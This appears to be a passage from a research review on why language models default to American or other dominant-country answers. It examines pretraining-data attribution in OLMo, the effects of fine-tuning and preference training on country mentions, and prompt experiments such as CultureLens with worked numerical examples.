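Suppose a corpus has 1,000 American texts about emergency calls, of which 50 name the United States, and 100 Indian texts, of which 60 name India. A count of country names would put India slightly ahead. But 950 of the American texts and only 40 of the Indian ones name no country. In those texts, a model completing "In an emergency, call" would have seen the American number about 24 times as often as the Indian one, compared with ten times as often in the whole corpus. Reporting bias would therefore make the United States look less important in a count of names while strengthening it as an unstated default.

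Writers rarely state universal facts and almost never tie them to a place; hardly anyone would write, for example, that water freezes when cooled in Kenya. A model forced to choose a country for such a fact therefore relies mostly on its prior. If the statement's style also affects the choice, American text that never names the United States could still contribute.

This explanation rests on reasoning, and the audits so far can't confirm it. FineWeb-CLaR labels addresses, and Sahu and colleagues label subjects, so neither shows how often people in each country leave out its name. Researchers could measure that by taking articles whose writers they can locate independently, such as those in local newspapers, and counting how many on the same subject name the country.

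### Tracing food and clothing back to documents

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced individual answers to the documents that could have produced them. They used OLMo-7B, a base model trained on Dolma, a collection of text that anyone can search. Each prompt named one of 110 cultures, as in "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", with a similar version for clothing. They collected 300 completions per culture on each topic and used another model to pick out the items, 2,370 foods and 1,002 kinds of clothing.

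They then used a method called MEMOed to decide whether OLMo had memorised the connection between an item and a culture. The first step is to find documents that mention both and check whether each is really about that culture. For a document that names culture *C* (the country or its people) $n_C$ times and all other cultures $n_{\text{other}}$ times, the test is

$$d_{\text{SNR}} = \log_2\left(\frac{n_C}{n_{\text{other}} + \epsilon}\right)$$

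where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a page about kimonos mentions Japan six times, Korea twice and China once, the result is $\log_2(6/3)$, or 1. A result of 0 or more means that Japan gets at least as many mentions as all the others together. Such a page counts if "kimono" and "Japan" occur within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is as much text as OLMo-7B can process at once.

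A page that scores between −1 and 0 counts only if the item and the culture are within two sentences of each other. A page with three mentions of Japan and five of other countries scores about −0.74, so it falls in this range. A page with two mentions of Japan and six of other countries scores about −1.58, so it doesn't count.

The second step turns these documents into a contribution score for the culture and the item *S*:

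$$\text{score}(C,S) = \frac{\text{documents that count for } C}{\text{all documents that contain } S}$$

If 1,000 documents contain "kimono" and 400 of them count for Japan, Japan's score is 0.40.

The last step compares this score with those of the other cultures for which OLMo produced the same item. Suppose OLMo mentioned kimonos for 20 cultures, and the 19 other than Japan each score 0.01. The mean is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.085, so Japan's z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above the mean, is roughly 4.4. Li and colleagues treat an item as memorised for a culture when the z-score is at least 2.6.

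The threshold works well for an item that belongs to one culture but badly for one that several cultures share. If three of the 20 cultures scored 0.40 and the rest 0.01, each of the three would have a z-score of about 2.4, which is too low for the item to count as memorised for any of them. The threshold is also a problem in small groups, because the highest possible z-score among *n* cultures is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 2.4 when *n* is 7. Li and colleagues use a different rule for items that appear for five cultures or fewer, but an item that appears for six or seven apparently can't count as memorised for any of them.

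Despite this, the results roughly matched the judgement of people born in eight of the countries, who said which items came from their culture or were typical of it. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food.

### What the traces show

OLMo had memorised more items for cultures that appear in more documents. Li and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would mean that ranking the cultures by documents and by memorised items gave the same order. OLMo had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45.

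The more documents a culture had on food or clothing, the more often its memorised items also appeared in answers about other cultures, with correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing. For food, answers about cultures that were rarer in the training text contained more of these borrowed items (a correlation of −0.52). OLMo described some South Korean neighbours as wearing kimonos, which looks like a mistake. Biryani is a less clear case, because the method links it to India and counts it as borrowed in answers about Pakistan, although it is a common dish in both countries.

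Most answers contained nothing distinctive. Li and colleagues call an item generic if OLMo produced it for more than half of the cultures, as it did with chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. Only 4% of the different foods and 11% of the different clothes were generic, but they appeared in 79% of answers about food and 91% of answers about clothing. Memorised items made up about 4% of food answers and 1% of clothing answers on average, with exceptions such as Mexico, where 42% of the food answers involved memorised items. Almost all the generic clothes were at least 1,000 times as common in Dolma as the memorised ones, which is probably why OLMo produced the generic ones instead.

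"Generic" may be a misleading description of jeans. MEMOed can link an item to a culture only through documents that name the culture, and Americans writing about jeans rarely mention that they are American, so it would find no strong link to the United States even if Americans had written much of the text. Some clothing that appears generic could be an unstated Western default. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, and jeans are now so widespread that both descriptions may be true.

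The prompts in this study always named a culture, so the results are most relevant to gaps in a model's knowledge and don't show which country OLMo would assume if the prompt named none. However, they show that frequent training text can override an explicit instruction about culture, which makes it more plausible that such text would also shape the answer when the prompt names no culture. Li and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a later version of OLMo-7B, but tested no other family of models.

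### More text and a wider range of countries

Models also tend to name more countries in languages with more text. Across CROQ's 24 languages, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a language's share of Common Crawl and the average number of countries that models named in it. Models named 157 countries in English and 38 in Amharic. The researchers suggest that when a model has little text in a language, it falls back on the countries where people speak it, or on safer and less varied answers.

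Some languages fit this explanation poorly. Models named 121 countries in Catalan and 114 in Japanese, although there is far more Japanese text on the web. They named 113 in Galician, which has very little text, but only 68 in Basque. Catalan and Galician, unlike Basque, are closely related to Spanish, so models may be drawing on what they learned from Spanish. If so, a language's own share of Common Crawl understates how much text supports the models' answers in it.

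Answers can also name more countries and still concentrate on a few. English has the most text and the longest list of countries, but models mentioned Japan more often in English than in any other language. More text seems to add rarely mentioned countries without removing the ones mentioned most often.

### Correlation and experiments with different training text

These correlations fit the idea that training text causes the skew, but they can't establish it, because countries with a lot of text differ from others in many ways. Japan, for example, has many documents and a famous cuisine with many distinctive dishes, and that fame could explain both the number of documents and the number of dishes a model remembers. Among the image captions, a country's share correlated at 0.82 with the size of its economy, so many of these comparisons could reflect wealth rather than text. The link between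 population and over-representation in LocQA has the same weakness.

The number of documents accounts for only about 45% of the variation in the cultures' ranking for food (a correlation of 0.67, squared) and 29% for clothing. MEMOed is stronger evidence than a correlation alone because it identifies specific documents that link an item to a culture. But nobody removed those documents and retrained the model to see whether the answer changed.

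*MAPLE* (2026) has a design that could separate these causes. It trained 33 small language models from scratch on news articles with known countries of origin. Some models learned from one continent's news and others from a mixture of four continents' news, all with the same total of 41.9 billion tokens. Further models learned from mixtures that left out one continent. Because the amount of text is fixed, a difference between these models can't come from one of them having trained on more text.

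The design also helps separate the effect of naming a country from the effect of writing from one. Half of the models in the main set were trained on articles that each began with a web address, country and continent, while the other half were trained on the same articles without this information. The label states where an article comes from even when the article itself doesn't, and the rest of the text is unchanged. If reporting bias helps create an unstated default, models trained with the labels should be better at associating local facts with the right countries.

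*MAPLE* covers questions whose answers depend on place, so it does not directly test universal facts. Researchers could ask models trained in this way the potassium question. If a model trained only on Asian news still answered with the United States, the amount of American-written text would be a poor explanation. If the answer changed with the training text, that would be much stronger evidence for this explanation than any of the correlations. However, news is a narrow kind of writing, and small models may respond to it differently from large ones.

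Changing the training text after pretraining has had mixed results. Sahu and colleagues took an already fine-tuned multilingual model and trained it further on only the 15% of a dataset that had cultural content. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on a test of etiquette, but fell by 0.8 points on everyday cultural knowledge and 5 points on mathematics. They selected text with any cultural content and did not balance it by country, so the result is weak evidence on whether equal shares of text would produce equal shares of answers. It does suggest that selecting the cultural parts of an existing dataset is not enough to improve a model's knowledge of different cultures.

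## The same models before and after fine-tuning

Developers often release both a base model and the instruction-tuned model built from it. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so they should show the same skew if that text alone caused it. A difference between them suggests that the later training affected the skew, provided that researchers tested both models fairly. Fair testing is difficult because a base model continues text instead of following instructions.

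### Country mentions before and after tuning

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked eight base models and their fine-tuned versions CROQ's 1,320 English questions. They gave the tuned models the usual prompt, but reworded it for the base models as a list of questions and answers for them to continue. The list began with questions about who wrote *1984* and the chemical symbol for water, followed by two sample answers about religion that each chose a country.

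| Model | Countries named, base → tuned | Normalised entropy | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 |
| Mistral-7B | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 |
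| Qwen2.5-7B | 147 → 150 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 142 → 118 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 |

Six of the eight models named more countries after tuning, yet entropy fell in every model except Gemma-2-9B, where it rose slightly. This can happen if a model names many new countries once or twice and its most common ones much more often. Judging by its description, the paper divides each entropy by the logarithm of the number of countries the model named, so naming more countries would by itself lower the figure. Without that division, entropy still falls in six models, but Gemma-2-27B becomes a second exception.

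Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that tuning sharply increases mentions of both Japan and the United States. For these English questions, the table supports this for Japan, whose mentions rose in every pair. American mentions rose in four pairs and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen models. On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, while mentions of the United States rose only from 299 to 343. Base models also left far more questions unanswered (243 on average, against 13 for tuned models), which lowers their counts. Among mentions of the 12 countries with published figures, the American share barely moved, from 31% to 33%, while Japan's rose from 15% to 33%.

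The different prompts could account for some of this. The researchers counted a question as unanswered if a base model chose one of the two sample countries. If either sample was Japan or the United States, that country's base count is too low. As a partial check, the researchers gave the base version of the prompt to three tuned OLMo models. Japan, the United States and India remained prominent, so the prompt's wording is unlikely to be the main cause.

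### Stage by stage in OLMo

The developers of OLMo publish the model after each stage of training, so readers can see when the change happens. Each cell below gives the figures for the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the finished model, in that order.

| Model | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the US | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 64, 130, 163 | 97, 520, 566 | 0.84, 0.63, 0.64 |
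| OLMo-2-32B | 61, 361, 221 | 216, 390, 368 | 0.77, 0.65, 0.71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 35, 395, 478 | 186, 212, 171 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 35, 453, 386 | 186, 213, 289 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.68 |

In all four cases, the sharpest change comes at supervised fine-tuning. Later training changed entropy only slightly, except in OLMo-2-32B, where it reversed half of the fall. The favoured country differs between models. Fine-tuning increased OLMo-2-7B's mentions of the United States more than fivefold, while in the Olmo-3 models it increased mentions of Japan more than tenfold and left the American count almost unchanged. Some of the increase for Japan, but far from all of it, arises because the Olmo-3 base model failed to answer 608 of the questions.

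The last two rows are not fully independent. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), they began fine-tuning the ordinary version from the Think model, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning. The ordinary version's jump therefore covers two rounds of fine-tuning, and its preference for Japan may have come from the first.

Research on the variety of responses in general also finds a large effect at this stage. For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras collected 16 responses to each prompt from several versions of Olmo 3, on 15 tasks from summaries to stories, and measured how much they differed in meaning. The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and almost nothing afterwards. The ordinary model lost 38% by the end of supervised fine-tuning and another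 23% in preference training. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and code, kept 93%.

Part of the drop in variety came from tuned models giving fewer wrong answers. But on a test of precise instruction-following, 83% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses. They also used the same temperature for every version, whereas Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used each model's default settings. In that second study, a lower default temperature in the tuned models would have concentrated their answers even if training had not.

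Variety of meaning is different from an even spread of countries, since both Olmo-3 models had an entropy of 0.66 in CROQ after supervised fine-tuning, although one had lost much more variety than the other. Studies also differ on which training stage is responsible for the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary their answers too much. The evidence that supervised fine-tuning is responsible is good for OLMo but weaker for models whose intermediate stages outsiders cannot test.

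### Longer lists of answers

Mor-Lan and colleagues used LocQA for a fairer comparison of about a dozen models before and after fine-tuning, from families including Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They gave both versions of each model the same three solved examples, translated into the language of the question. The examples asked what 2+2 is, which ocean is the largest and which planet is closest to the Sun, which encourages a short answer without hinting at a country.

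Tuning raised the US bias score in every family. Larger models had higher scores than smaller ones, both before and after tuning. But among countries that share a language, tuning usually reduced the distortion, which Mor-Lan and colleagues measure as the average distance of each country's lift from 1.

They attribute both results to tuned models listing more answers as a way of being helpful. A base model might answer the Korean question about phone codes with just +82, while the tuned model adds the American +1, which raises its US bias score. In Spanish, a tuned model might list the answers for Mexico, Spain and Peru instead of only Mexico's. This spreads its mentions more evenly over Spanish-speaking countries, so their lifts move closer to 1.

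The figures fit the first half of this explanation very well. The US bias score rose more in models where tuning added more answers, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation between the number of added answers and the fall in regional distortion was only 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few models.

Even the 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a longer list has more chances to include the American answer. If the count of answers includes the American one, adding an American answer also raises both quantities. A better test would limit every model to one answer and measure how much of the increase remained.

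Listing also doesn't explain which country the model adds. A helpful model could add the Japanese or Brazilian phone code just as easily, so something must already make the American one more likely. Tuning seems to change how often the model has room for a second answer. This fits Dhingra's observation that current models tend to put several perspectives into one response and vary less between responses. It may also explain why American mentions rose so little in CROQ, where the prompt told the model to be brief and choose a place.

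### How a small preference grows

Tuning can also concentrate answers without favouring any country that the base model did not already favour. Suppose a base model, asked where plants need potassium, would give five countries 40%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 5% of its answers. Raising each share to a power γ and rescaling so that they add up to 1 gives

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_k p_k^{\gamma}}$$

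With γ = 2, the squares are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.265. The first country's new share is 0.16 divided by 0.265, or about 60%.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Country 5 | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares (%) | 40 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Squared and rescaled (%) | 60 | 15 | 15 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Always the likeliest (%) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

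The ratio between the first country and the last grows from 8 to 64, although the model has learned nothing new about either. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect, with γ = 1/temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the answers approach those in the third row.

Preference training can build a similar change into the model itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to what they call typicality bias: people tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even when a less familiar response is just as good. They write the reward that a response *y* earns for a prompt *x*, leaving aside a noise term, as

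$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Preference training usually maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is

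$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

When several responses are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's shares raised to the power 1 + α/β. The potassium question is an example, because "Kenya" is as good an answer as "the United States". If α equals β, the power is 2 and the shares change as in the table. If α is four times β, the power is 5 and the first country gets 93%.

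To check that α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings, where both responses in a pair had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. These estimates can't be turned directly into a power for the potassium question, because β differs between training runs and the estimates use the average probability per token. They also don't measure preferences between countries. An American answer is probably more typical of English text than a Kenyan one, but nobody appears to have tested whether raters prefer it for that reason.

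Researchers disagree about the penalty's role. In the formula above, the penalty does no harm by itself, because tied answers keep their original shares when α is zero. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues instead that the penalty makes models overweight majority opinions. For a universal fact, either mechanism would favour whichever country was already ahead.

This could explain how Japan overtook the United States in the two smaller Qwen models after tuning. Raising shares to a power never reverses the order of two countries on a single question, but it can reverse their totals over many questions. Suppose a base model gives the United States 30% on each of 100 questions, and gives Japan 35% on 60 of them and 0% on the other 40. The United States leads overall, by 30% to 21%. If the model instead always gives its most likely answer, and no third country reaches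 30% on any question, Japan leads by 60% to 40%.

A bigger difficulty is that typicality bias operates in preference training, yet OLMo's answers changed most at supervised fine-tuning, where the model only imitates examples. Typicality bias could still explain this change if the examples come from models that have already been through preference training, as many do.

### Who writes the examples

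In early instruction tuning, people wrote many of the examples and made most of the comparisons. OpenAI reported that the people who did this for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that most later collections of human preferences include no such information.

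The study followed Llama 2 and Mistral models through tuning. By then, other models were producing much of the tuning data. Of the four finished chat models, only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human comparisons, while Tülu, Starling and Zephyr were trained on comparisons made by GPT-4. Zephyr's fine-tuning examples came from UltraChat, a machine-written collection that was 99.9% English. Tülu's examples were 13% non-English, mostly by accident, because the data included conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT.

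Tuning helped speakers of every kind of English that Ryan and colleagues tested, but unequally. When models guessed a secret word from a transcript of spoken hints, the gap between American, Indian and Nigerian English grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17 after tuning. On opinion surveys, the base models agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans, while the tuned models agreed more with Americans. The models are old and neither test covered everyday facts, but the study was an early sign that tuning could favour Americans without anyone intending it.

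More recent training relies even more heavily on other models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Think version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two models, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary version then trained on about 2.2 million more examples, drawing on several OpenAI models. Many of the prompts came from real users, through a collection called WildChat, but the *Olmo 3* paper says that the developers replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with answers from GPT-4.1. So even when a question came from a user in Nairobi, the model may learn an answer that reflects GPT-4.1's default country.

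Olmo-3 learned to reason from two teacher models, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, and might have picked up its preference for Japan from them. Its mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 453 after this training. In CROQ's main test, Qwen and DeepSeek models mentioned Japan far more often than the United States, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. CROQ did not test the two teachers themselves, so this explanation is an inference from related models. Researchers could check it by fine-tuning one base model twice on the same prompts, with answers from a different teacher each time.

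*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models acting as judges also prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. If so, replacing human raters with GPT-4 would not remove the bias toward typical text that Zhang and colleagues found in people.

Fine-tuning can do all this with a fairly small number of examples. For OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for preference training and 29,900 for reinforcement learning, compared with 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text. The examples may not be more American than that text, since Nayeem and Rafiei found similar shares of American English in both. Counting the countries that the examples mention would be far more useful than comparing dialects, and anyone could do it because OLMo's developers publish their training data.

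### A new skew or an old one made larger

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues attribute the skew mainly to supervised fine-tuning rather than pretraining. For the United States, their figures fit better with fine-tuning amplifying an existing skew. The United States was already the most mentioned country in six of the eight base models, by a wide margin in most of them, and its average share barely changed after fine-tuning. The LocQA results also fit this explanation, since tuned models added the American answer far more often than expected by chance.

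Preferences from pretraining can also survive training with a reward model that favors different countries. The reward model used to score Starling's responses during training ranked countries much as American citizens did in a 2017 poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But when Ryan and colleagues compared the probabilities that chat models assigned to statements praising different countries, Starling's ranking stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral and bore little relation to the reward model's. They suggest that the training prompts rarely raised such questions, so the reward model had little effect on the answers. Prompting results also suggest that tuning may hide a base model's variety without removing it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking a tuned model for several responses with their probabilities recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing.

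The tuned Qwen models' frequent mentions of China are much harder to explain as amplification. Tuning raised mentions of China from 32 to 310 in Qwen2.5-7B, from 35 to 140 in the 32B model and from 67 to 192 in the 72B model. It cut them by more than half in all five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. All the questions were in English, and the base Qwen models had named China less often than most of the other base models. The developers' examples seem to have taught the Qwen models something new.

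Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a similar change in one of the same models when they studied international disputes. They asked seven models, each before and after fine-tuning, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. Before tuning, six of the seven were close to neutral about China. Qwen2.5-7B went from near neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1 after tuning. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region.

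Seven pairs is a small sample, and Bladon and Bent accept that the base models may have had preferences that their test did not reveal. Judging who was in the right is also a very different task from choosing where plants need potassium. Tuning does not always shift a model towards its developer's home country, either. Mistral is French, but tuning cut its model's mentions of France in CROQ from 41 to 18 and nearly quadrupled those of the United States. *Whose Norms?* (2026) likewise found that tuning pushed some model families towards following cultural norms and others towards individual preferences.

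Pretraining and fine-tuning most likely both contribute. Pretraining gives English-speaking models a preference for the United States, and fine-tuning makes it more visible by concentrating the shares further and making the lists longer. Fine-tuning examples can also add preferences that the base model hardly showed, as with China in Qwen and probably Japan in Olmo-3.

None of these studies used universal facts, but the potassium question could separate the two effects quite cleanly. Researchers could put it to each stage of OLMo with the list of countries rotated, and read the probability of each country directly instead of sampling answers. If tuning only sharpens, then for any two countries *i* and *j*,

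$$\log\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \gamma \log\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

where the primes mark the tuned model. Plotting the left side against the logarithm on the right for every pair of countries would give a straight line through zero with slope γ. If one country's pairs consistently fell off the line, tuning would have changed the model's preference for that country in particular.

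## Experiments that name the country, change internal states or retrain the model

When a model gives an American answer to a question about another country, it may lack the local knowledge or have it and not use it. Researchers can distinguish these two causes by changing one thing, such as the prompt, the model's internal state or its training, and checking whether the local answer appears.

### Naming the country in the prompt

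Mor-Lan and colleagues asked the models the LocQA questions again with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those above 70% accuracy.

This doesn't mean that better models make more American errors in total. Suppose one model gets 75 of 100 questions right and gives the American answer in 5 of its 25 errors. A better model gets 90 right and gives the American answer in 4 of its 10 errors. The American share of errors doubles from 20% to 40%, but the number of American errors falls from 5 to 4. If *U* is the number of American errors and *O* the number of other errors, the share is

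$$\frac{U}{U+O}$$

which rises whenever the other errors fall faster than the American ones.

Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the American answer is not just a random fallback for missing knowledge, but in some cases it could still be one. Strong models probably fail mostly on obscure facts, such as when the tax year ends in a small country, and the American answer may be the only one they have learned. To check this, researchers could ask each failed question several times in different words, since a model that sometimes gives the right answer has probably learned it.

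When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, it answered orange. When the question mentioned Japan, it correctly answered green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured how common this is in seven models, using Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question had two options, such as an American name and a local one. They compared two ways of asking:

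$$\text{gap} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{English, country stated}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{local language, no country})$$

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 in Bengali for Aya-8b, a model built to be multilingual. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion-parameter version.

The two prompts differ in language as well as in whether they state the country, so a model that handles Bengali poorly would show a gap even if it didn't default to American answers. But adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap in every model. One word can't have improved a model's Bengali, so most of the gap must come from knowledge the model had but did not use. Stating the country also raised accuracy for the United States in English, which suggests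 that an English prompt alone does not make a model default fully to American answers.

Naming the country in the prompt makes open-ended writing less varied and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues collected 30 responses to each of 24 story prompts and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. When the prompt named the country, similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in the smaller Gemma 2 and from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o. A judge model also rated these stories as more stereotyped.

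Tests in a local language can understate a model's knowledge of the place. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared English with local languages in about 80 models and 13 locales, using both general and culture-specific questions. Suppose a model scores 70% in English and 50% in Swahili on general questions, and 65% in English and 60% in Swahili on questions about Kenya. Switching to Swahili lowers its accuracy by 20 points on general questions but only 5 on Kenyan ones, so Swahili seems to give it a 15-point advantage in retrieving its knowledge of Kenya.

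The study found this kind of advantage in nearly all settings, after using a statistical model to adjust for differences between questions. The calculation assumes that weak Swahili harms both kinds of question equally, which may not be true. If it is roughly true, that harm could explain why GPT-4 did worse on Kenyan customs in Swahili than in English.

### CultureLens and the English-speaking default

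In October 2026, *The Culture Within* introduced CultureLens, the largest test of what naming a country does. It has 9,261 scenarios based on customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, which a host in Indonesia would normally put aside to open later. The researchers took the customs from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site, and used a DeepSeek model to write the scenarios.

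Three open models had to give advice in their own words. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the custom. Their judgments agreed with those of human annotators about 86% of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 44 | 40 | 52 |
| Country | 58 | 63 | 75 |
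| Country and the correct custom | 93 | 93 | 96 |
| Country and a false custom | 18 | 16 | 43 |

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States better than those of the other 70 countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the model. Naming the country cut this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. About two thirds of the gap therefore came from the models defaulting to these five countries rather than from failing to learn about the others. The original gap may be large partly because the customs came from an Australian guide to other cultures, which has good reason to stress customs that would surprise Australians. A model that defaults to English-speaking countries would get those customs wrong.

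Even with the country named, between 25% and 42% of the answers did not fully match the custom. The researchers also had the models choose between two options, and scores were higher, at 76% for Llama, 84% for Gemma and 87% for Qwen. They conclude that models choose the documented behaviour far more often than they produce it, which would suggest more unused knowledge. But guessing alone gets half of two-option questions right. If a model knows the custom in a fraction *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, its score is

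$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

Solving for *k* gives 51% for Llama, 67% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen, close to the 58%, 63% and 75% in the table. The correction is crude, because a model without the relevant knowledge may not guess evenly. Still, it suggests that many of the remaining errors come from missing knowledge. The jump to over 90% when the prompt gives the correct custom fits that explanation.

### How far a country's name moves the internal state

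The same study's measure of how far a country's name moves a model's internal state can be written as a formula. If $h_0$ is the state with no country in the prompt and $h_c$ the state with country *c* named, the shift is the distance between them, relative to the size of the first:

$$\text{shift}(c) = \frac{\lVert h_c - h_0 \rVert}{\lVert h_0 \rVert}$$

A real state contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If $h_0$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. If naming the United States changes it to (3, 5), the distance is 1 and the shift is 0.2. If naming Thailand changes it to (6, 8), the distance is 5 and the shift is 1.

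The simplest explanation for the small American shift is that the models already default to an American setting, so the name adds little. Another possibility is that "United States" is such a common phrase that it changes the internal state less than a rarer name would, regardless of which customs the model defaults to. The researchers' comparison of the shifts with the models' answers favours the first explanation. Larger shifts went with better answers even without the five English-speaking countries, with correlations of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.59, and a rare name would not by itself make the advice more accurate.

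### False customs in the prompt

The last row of the table comes from prompts that named the country but stated a false custom, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. All three models did worse with these prompts than with no information. Llama and Gemma also did worse than when the prompt stated the false custom without naming the country. Llama's share of correct answers fell from 28% to 18% when the country was added.

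The models still had the correct knowledge. The researchers blocked Llama and Gemma from using the words of the false custom while computing their answers. When a model had answered correctly from the country's name alone, this raised correct answers from 26% to 89% in Llama and from 18% to 86% in Gemma. When a model had answered wrongly from the name alone, correct answers rose only to 14% in Llama and 26% in Gemma. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers removed one influence and the right answer returned mainly where the model had known it.

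Accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false custom. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, correct answers fell to between 5% and 8%. When the user expressed doubt about it, they rose to 43% in Llama, 60% in Gemma and 91% in Qwen. A system that looks up cultural information before answering could therefore make a model less accurate if the source is wrong.

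Ordinary fine-tuning on correct advice for named countries improved answers based on the country alone, by 12 points in Llama, 10 in Gemma and 5 in Qwen. But it also made the models more likely to follow false customs, and correct answers in those cases fell to between 4% and 15%. Adding training examples in which the right response corrected a false custom raised correct answers to between 85% and 92%, and to similar levels for eight countries left out of the training.

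After this training, the models scored 5 to 7 points lower when the stated custom was true, because they sometimes rejected correct information. They also followed genuine requests from people in the scenario less often. All of the training prompts named a country, so this fix protects a model's knowledge of the named country but does not train it to change its default answers when a prompt names none.

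### Where knowledge is missing

For some cultures, the main problem does seem to be a lack of knowledge. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) studied three models of about 8 billion parameters with a method called Culturescope. This method takes the internal state behind a model's answer, inserts it into a second prompt that asks for a list of cultural items, and collects what the model writes. For a question about Greek holiday destinations, the list included Santorini and Athens but also Istanbul.

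They then counted how much of one country's distinctive material also appeared in the lists for another. The overlap was often strong between neighbours and stronger in one direction than the other, for example from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. This suggests that a model can blend a country with a better-documented neighbour, which is a different problem from defaulting to the United States.

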